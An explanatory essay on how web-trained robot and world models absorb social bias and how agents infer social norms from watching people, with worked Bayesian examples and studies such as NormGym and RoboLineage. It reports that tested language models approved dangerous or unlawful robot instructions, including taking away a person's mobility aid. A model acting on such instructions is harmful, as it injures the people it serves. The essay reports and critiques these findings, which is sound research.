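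A 2022 experiment led by the roboticist Andrew Hundt showed how associations from the web can affect what a robot does. It used an existing robot program built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) reports that the program identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people, and chose women as "doctors" less often than men. The program also accepted commands that referred to a "criminal", although nobody can recognise a criminal from a face.

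Equal error rates wouldn't solve that last problem, as FairLens later showed with a model that judged nearly everyone. Hundt's team had already warned that correcting disparities would not be enough.

Many later robots use a language model to choose their actions. In a design called SayCan, the robot has a fixed list of actions, and the language model estimates how likely each one is to help carry out the instruction. If a description of the person changes those estimates, it can change what the robot does.

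Azeem and colleagues tested several language models on decisions such as how a robot should behave around someone or whom it should trust. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not those described as "European" or "able-bodied". Every model also approved some dangerous or unlawful instructions, including taking away a person's mobility aid.

The models tested are now old, and the tests scored their answers, not the behaviour of robots working among people. The tests are also only indirect evidence about world models. V-JEPA 2 learned from video without text, so it had no captions that could link a face to the word "criminal". Cosmos 3 is more likely to have such associations because it started from a vision-language model and learned from captioned video.

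### Whether scale and fine-tuning remove the bias

Developers could reply that these biases don't last, because a large enough dataset contains every kind of person and place, and because later training on the robot's own task replaces whatever the model wrongly learned from the web.

When Assran and colleagues increased their training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, average performance on their recognition tests rose by one point, with larger gains on tests of appearance. After further training on just 62 hours of teleoperated robot video, their model, V-JEPA 2, could plan how to pick up and place objects in two laboratories that were not in the data. Training on 500 hours of American driving also greatly improved Wayve's British model. FairLens found very large differences between current models, so developers' choices can evidently remove many unfounded judgements.

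Making a dataset larger doesn't change its proportions if the same rules decide what to keep. Azeem and colleagues cite research in which CLIP's biases got worse as the model was scaled up. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found demographic disparities in five leading models. *Bias in the Picture* (2025), which used 1,343 questions about news photographs, found that models often amplified stereotypes about gender and occupation. Models that described the pictures more faithfully weren't necessarily less biased, so general improvement may not fix the problem.

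The effect of fine-tuning depends on which parts of the model it changes. For the robot stage, Assran and colleagues kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, which discarded much of what the old predictor had learned about how people behave. The new one learned what happens next from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm at a table, which presumably contain little about people. But the encoder still determines which differences the system can detect. If it gives nearly the same numbers to a person offering a cup and a person holding one, the new predictor will have little basis for distinguishing them.

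When NVIDIA later specialises Cosmos 3 for video generation, it mixes in some of the original training data so that the model keeps its broad visual knowledge. The training stage before that filters data even more strictly for resolution and attractiveness, which could strengthen a selection effect instead of removing it.

Judging from how the training works, fine-tuning probably corrects a model's predictions of the behaviour that the new data cover and leaves much of the rest unchanged. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one world model on different amounts of local footage and compare the copies' predictions of how people there will behave.

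### What outsiders can test

An auditor without the training data can still change one thing in the input and see whether the output changes. Chen and colleagues did this with 480 images in which only the face differed, not the clothes or background. This avoids a weakness of the Ring camera study, where neighbourhoods differed in many ways at once. The size of the disparities depended heavily on whether the models had to choose between two people, guess someone's circumstances or suggest a salary, so a good result on one task is little reassurance about the others.

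World models such as V-JEPA 2 allow a similar test, with the prediction error $S$ as a measure of surprise. Suppose a model's error is 2.0 for an orderly queue in a familiar kind of shop and 2.6 for people crowding around the counter. In an unfamiliar shop in another city, the errors are 3.1 and 3.7. The unfamiliar setting raises both errors by 1.1, which could be mistaken for an effect of crowding if only the two crowded scenes were compared. Crowding itself adds 0.6 in each shop, so the model would seem to predict queues over crowding equally strongly in both cities, even if people in the second one rarely queue.

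*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) compares the predictions of V-JEPA models trained on video from children's head cameras with those of models trained on web video. But the models also differ in size and training time. One of the web-trained models has an encoder with about seven times as many parameters as the child-camera models' encoders, and one child-camera model was trained for nearly six times as long as the other. To attribute a difference in predictions to the recordings, a team would have to train otherwise identical models on each collection.

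Tests like these can show that a model treats two groups or places differently, but usually not why. If a model predicts scenes in crowded markets poorly, perhaps few people filmed them, and the remedy is to collect more video. Or perhaps a filter removed the footage, and the remedy is to change the filter. An auditor also can't rule out that the test clips were in the training data, or tell a person whether their video was used.

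### Keeping a record of the data

Answering those questions requires a record of what the developer collected, kept and used. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a record for teams training their own robots. The system links each recorded attempt to a review, the decision to use or exclude it, the resulting fixed dataset and the policy trained on that dataset. Excluded attempts stay in the record, so people can later see what was left out and why.

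AI agents do most of the reviewing and refer unclear cases to a person. On 500 attempts at 25 tasks, their decisions matched the experts' consensus 96.4% of the time, and they accepted about 2% of the attempts that the experts had rejected. Across eight tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% when experts prepared the data. Work other than recording fell from about 90 to 14 minutes per 30 attempts.

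The team also used the record to help decide what to collect next. After three rounds of new demonstrations, a robot stacked cubes in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 70.0% when the planning agent had no access to earlier rounds. The tests covered only three combinations of robot and learning method, all on object-handling tasks.

For a web-trained model, a similar record would show how often each filter rejected each kind of clip, which an outsider can't work out from the model. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. RoboLineage's records take up 68 kilobytes per attempt. At that size, records for Cosmos-Predict2.5's 6 billion clips would need about 420 terabytes, and NVIDIA's system already handles petabytes. NVIDIA also sorts its clips by type and made the first Cosmos dataset searchable with ordinary text, so it could probably produce many of these counts now.

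A record that starts when a company downloads a video won't show who filmed it, whether they staged it or whether the people in it agreed to be filmed. RoboLineage works within one team, where somebody can ask the operator. For web video, a company could at least record the original page, upload date and stated location, and publish the rates at which its filters kept videos. Outsiders could then check the filters without the company releasing footage of people who never agreed to appear in a training set.

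## Agents that infer rules by watching people

The systems described so far copy or predict what people do. Some researchers instead build agents (robots or programs that choose their own actions) that watch people and infer a rule. A rule can cover situations the agent has never met, and a person can read it and object to it. But a recording shows only what people do, so the agent has to infer from their behaviour what they think one ought to do.

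### A wheelchair that learned to keep right

Johnson and Kuipers (2018), in *Socially-Aware Navigation Using Topological Maps and Social Norm Learning*, had a robot wheelchair called Vulcan learn where in a corridor to drive. Vulcan drove itself around University of Michigan buildings and tracked nearby pedestrians with lasers. It expressed each pedestrian's position as a number from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right wall, relative to the direction of travel. The program divided this range into equal bins and counted:

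$$p_n=\frac{c_n}{\sum_m c_m}$$

Here $c_n$ is the number of sightings in bin $n$, and $p_n$ is the estimated probability that a pedestrian walks there. The learned "rule" is just these probabilities. The program kept separate counts for situations such as an oncoming person on the left, and for the places where people cross from one area into another. It ignored which corridor each sighting came from, so Vulcan could use the probabilities in buildings it had never visited. Vulcan's route planner already weighed progress against the risk of collision, and the team added a penalty for positions where few pedestrians walked.

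They then ran the old and new planners for about 90 minutes each around the same figure-of-eight loop, among people who didn't know about the experiment:

| | Without the learned rule | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan's average position in corridors | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Pedestrians' average position in corridors | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Oncoming people who passed on Vulcan's left | 25 of 42 | 54 of 61 |
| Average passing distance | 0.50 m | 0.52 m |

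Vulcan learned to keep right. A longer account, *Topological Mapping and Navigation in Real-World*, adds that the old planner often led to a "collision avoidance dance", in which Vulcan and a pedestrian both dodged to the same side. With the new planner, often neither had to slow down.

Pedestrians also moved 15–20 cm further right when Vulcan did. Johnson and Kuipers interpret this as people following the norm more strongly around a robot that follows it too. A simpler explanation is that an oncoming wheelchair that keeps to its own right leaves free space on your right. The team could have distinguished the two explanations by making Vulcan keep left and checking whether people moved left.

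According to the paper, Vulcan detects a bias in where people walk and "interprets this bias as a social norm". The researchers built that interpretation into the program, and nothing in the counts supports it. The counts would have looked the same if people had kept right to avoid a row of open lockers, and Vulcan would then have kept right in empty corridors without lockers too. The researchers were probably correct in this case, since Golchoubian and colleagues found that North Americans prefer to pass each other on the right.

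### Bayesian rule induction

Bayesian rule induction can take account of what people want, which counting where they walk does not. It starts with a list of candidate rules, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as people act. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built simulated agents that assume everyone else is pursuing their own interests within a shared set of rules, so if somebody passes up an obvious benefit, the agents can infer that a rule may be the reason.

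For a candidate rule $\nu$ and an observed action $a$, the update in terms of odds is:

$$\frac{P(\nu\mid a)}{P(\text{no }\nu\mid a)}=\frac{P(a\mid\nu)}{P(a\mid\text{no }\nu)}\cdot\frac{P(\nu)}{P(\text{no }\nu)}$$

The agent computes $P(a\mid\nu)$ by planning as the other agent would if the rule existed. Planning gives each action a value $Q$, and the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q}$, so actions with higher values are more likely but not certain.

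As an invented example, suppose picking an apple is worth 2 points to somebody, walking past it is worth 0, and breaking a rule against picking loses them 3 points. Without the rule, they walk past 12% of the time. With it, picking is worth −1, and they walk past 73% of the time. Seeing one person walk past an apple therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 6, and seeing a second person do so multiplies them by about 6 again.

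In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps in a simulated orchard. Apples grew back faster near other apples and more slowly when the river was dirty. The experienced agents followed five rules. One forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. The learner had a list of 68 possible rules and accepted any that reached a probability of 95%.

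After 300 steps, the agent had accepted 83% of the real rules, on average over 13 runs. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that trial-and-error methods need. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly four real rules and nine false ones. Watching for longer helped it find real rules but also led it to accept more false ones. After 75 steps, 47% of the accepted rules had been real.

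Some of the false rules were near-duplicates of real ones, with a slightly different pollution threshold. The learner evaluated each rule as if it were the only one, so evidence for one also counted towards similar rules. Other false rules were what the paper calls "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move above that level and inferred that moving then was prohibited.

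The learner also made the opposite error, often treating a duty that was hard to fulfil as no duty. Farmers had to pay their cleaner in apples, but this meant running after the cleaner, and they often failed. After 300 steps the learner gave this rule an average probability of only 0.4.

In another experiment, three agents started with no rules and learned only from each other. They tried out possible rules, took each other's behaviour as evidence and eventually agreed on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose. If several robots in a building learned from one another this way, they could settle on a rule that no person there had held.

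### Fifty people and a lawn

An example with invented numbers shows how much such an inference depends on where the footage came from. Fifty people pass a lawn on video and none of them crosses it. Suppose each person would cross with a probability of 2% if there were a rule against it and 10% if there weren't. The evidence for a rule is then:

$$\frac{P(\text{no crossings}\mid\text{rule})}{P(\text{no crossings}\mid\text{no rule})}=\frac{0.98^{50}}{0.90^{50}}\approx\frac{0.364}{0.00515}\approx 71$$

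The footage is about 71 times as likely if there is a rule as if there is none. An agent that gave a rule a 10% chance before seeing the footage would raise that to 89%.

But suppose somebody edited the footage to remove anyone who crossed. The video would then show no crossings whether or not there was a rule, so both probabilities are 1 and the evidence favours neither. An agent that doesn't know about the editing still calculates 71 to 1, and its confidence is unjustified. More footage makes the error worse. With a hundred people, the agent would calculate about 5,000 to 1, when the correct answer would still be 1 to 1.

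Removing only some of the crossings weakens the evidence almost as much as removing all of them. If the editor kept one crossing in ten, fifty clips without a crossing would favour a rule against crossing by only 1.6 to 1. A privacy filter could have a similar effect unintentionally, because removing children would also remove many of the people most likely to run across a lawn.

A record of the deleted clips would solve the problem. If the record showed that the editor had removed five people for crossing, the agent would have 5 crossings among 55 people, and the evidence would be about 44 to 1 against a rule. Even with three deletions, the evidence would be slightly against a rule. The fifty remaining clips are the same however many were deleted, so the agent can't work out the number by studying them.

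The 2% and 10% figures also need a basis. If the grass is muddy, perhaps only 2% of people would cross it even without a rule, and then unedited footage wouldn't be evidence of a rule either.

### Habit and obligation

People may behave alike without feeling obliged to, for example because of mud, because they are copying each other or because they are taking their usual route. Conversely, they may break a rule so often that their behaviour shows little sign of it. If Tesla is right that only 0.5% of drivers stop fully at stop signs, an agent that watched drivers would probably conclude that no rule requires a full stop.

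Other people's reactions to a breach are better evidence of obligation than the behaviour itself, but current language models often fail to use them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer among agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group had an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and answered "No response." to anyone who broke it. Individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. A separate model helped the newcomer by studying the group's messages and editing the newcomer's.

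The models that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. In one case, the rule was to include a symbol, but the model wrote that messages also needed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Models that compared accepted messages with rejected ones copied fewer habits, but still copied some.

The team then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the helper models, did more than 50% worse at the questions and at following the rule. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with research on children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when it puts them at a disadvantage. The experiment involved only text, so a robot might copy a person's limp or detour less readily than a chatbot copies a word. Still, it is good evidence that a model can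 follow a rule in a test without knowing which part of its behaviour is the rule.

### Obedience while somebody is watching

People may keep off a lawn because they think it is wrong to cross or because a guard is standing next to it. If people with either motive would cross 2% of the time, watching fifty people walk around the lawn gives an agent no evidence of which motive they have. The agent can still predict what people will do while the guard is there, but it can't learn from this behaviour alone whether they disapprove of crossing.

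The agent could also learn the wrong rule for its own behaviour. If the guard appears in all the footage, "never cross" and "don't cross while a guard is watching" fit equally well, but only the first forbids crossing at night, when the guard is gone.

Filming the lawn without the guard would help, but people who notice a camera may behave as if a guard were there. A hidden camera avoids this but records people without their consent. Even with a hidden camera, people who cross when they think nobody is watching may still believe they shouldn't, as many speeding drivers seem to.

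### Rules that nobody breaks on camera

Some breaches never appear in the data because they are dangerous, rare or unthinkable. Researchers can still infer a prohibition if they know what the people in the recording wanted. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, start from three conditions that hold when somebody pursues a goal as well as a rule allows:

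$$c\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda c=0$$

Here $c$ is negative when an action is well within the rule and zero when it is at the limit, and $\lambda$ measures how much the person would gain if the rule were slightly looser. Since their product is zero, the person can gain from a looser rule only when the action is at the limit. Somebody who walks along the edge of the lawn to reach a bench on the far side therefore provides evidence of a rule, while somebody across the street provides none.

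Their program also learns from the demonstrations how actions change the situation. It uses that knowledge to generate nearby alternatives that would have served the demonstrator's goal better and treats them as probably forbidden, since the demonstrator didn't choose them. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that work from fixed data, and it needed no examples of violations.

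The method assumes that demonstrators act almost optimally and, in its main version, that the program knows their goals. Someone who walks round the lawn to greet a friend would mislead the program. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that requests the demonstrations expected to be most informative. For the lawn, it might request a demonstration of someone walking between two points on opposite sides.

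A rule inferred this way may also differ from the one people had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover the situations from which a failure is unavoidable, not just the failures. For example, a careful person pushing a loaded trolley never gets within a metre of a wall at full speed, because the trolley couldn't stop in time. The learned rule would forbid getting that close at that speed as well as hitting the wall, and the distance it requires would depend on the trolley's brakes. A heavy delivery robot that learned its limits from people on foot, who can stop within a step, might therefore not leave itself enough room to stop.

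These methods can't detect rules against things people have no wish to do. People don't stand in front of a fire exit for an hour, but footage can't show that a rule is stopping them, because they have no reason to want to. A robot looking for a quiet place to charge might well choose that spot.

### Stating the rule

Telling an agent the rule avoids much of the difficulty of inferring it from behaviour. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) gives a traffic example in which several models learned only from drivers who obeyed a hidden rule at a crossing. The models all detected violations that resembled the data, but disagreed about unfamiliar situations. Adding the written rule "never be on the crosswalk with a pedestrian on it" gave a model guidance for situations with no examples.

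Language models are fairly good at following rules they have been given. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of household robots, took 57 runs in which models had followed the house rules and repeated them with the rules reversed. The models followed the reversed rules in 56 of them, so they were evidently using the instructions and not just their general idea of how homes work. Because the repeated runs were all ones in which the models had already followed the rules, this result doesn't show how often models follow house rules overall.

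Written rules also reflect who wrote them and when. In a home, whoever sets up the robot probably writes them, and the lodger or the cleaner may have had no say. A sign telling people to keep off the grass may date from last year's reseeding. People also leave out whatever they consider obvious. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) point out in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* that somebody who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean the rule to apply only while they are using it.

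### Recording who gets corrected

One robot learned partly from being corrected. If it reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!", it learns that the mug belongs to Casey and that this is why it shouldn't pick the mug up. It can generalise from several such corrections to other people's belongings. It assumes that anything nobody has forbidden is allowed, so it may do harm before somebody objects.

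An agent might infer rules by watching others get corrected. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormGym* with 50 arbitrary rules in simulated places such as a café. A newcomer spent 200 steps among other agents, and a red X immediately marked any agent that broke the rule. The researchers then gave the newcomer new tasks, and it passed a task only if it finished without breaking the rule.

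Among the models, Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 55.3% of the tests in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.0%, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule. People passed 88%, though this counts only the best performance for each rule.

The models learned most from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. It then saw 173 such moves go unpunished, and although any one of them disproved the rule, it dropped the rule only after being penalised itself. In a home, each of those penalties would mean that the robot had annoyed or injured someone. Fine-tuning a small model raised its score on unfamiliar rules from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from others' behaviour.

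Oldenburg and Tan's much simpler program did learn from compliance, but it had the advantage of a short list that included the right answers.

Real corrections are much harder to learn from than an explicit signal such as a red X. Wynn and colleagues note that people often express disapproval through silence or avoidance, without saying which rule somebody broke. Many worn-camera recordings have no sound, so even a shouted "Don't!" would be missing. People are also selective about whom they correct. If a guard shouts at half of the teenagers who cross a lawn but only 5% of the adults, an agent could conclude that the rule applies mainly to teenagers, mistaking the guard's prejudice for the community's norm.

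### Asking people

Researchers can also ask people directly. In the lawn example, one honest answer from a gardener might be more informative than fifty clips. Malle, Rosen and colleagues, in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose finding out which norms matter in a community, teaching them to the robot, and then repeatedly checking its behaviour using feedback from the community. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods in which the agent itself asks others to confirm a rule it suspects.

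Survey results still depend on who answers. Golchoubian and colleagues recruited their participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and accepted only workers in the United States and Canada with a record of approved work. Each was paid $2 for a survey that took 24 minutes on average. The youngest was 18, so the survey can't show how a child would want a self-driving cart to behave. It also included nobody living in a country that drives on the left. Asking a language model instead would be cheaper, but the models that advised on calling the police gave inconsistent answers even about similar videos.

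These sources are most useful when they have different weaknesses. Footage can show that people ignore a sign, and a survey can show whether they feel bad about it. If they all come from one landlord's cameras, signs and staff, agreement among them is much weaker evidence.

An agent that remains unsure also needs a threshold for acting. Tan and colleagues give the example of a robot that has been told to clear a table and is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to somebody. It leaves the wallet alone only if 75% is above a threshold that the user has set. The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A robot should walk round a lawn on fairly weak evidence of a rule against crossing it, because being wrong wastes only a few seconds. It should need stronger evidence of a rule against entering a bedroom, because wrongly inferring one might lead it to leave someone on the floor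 after a fall.
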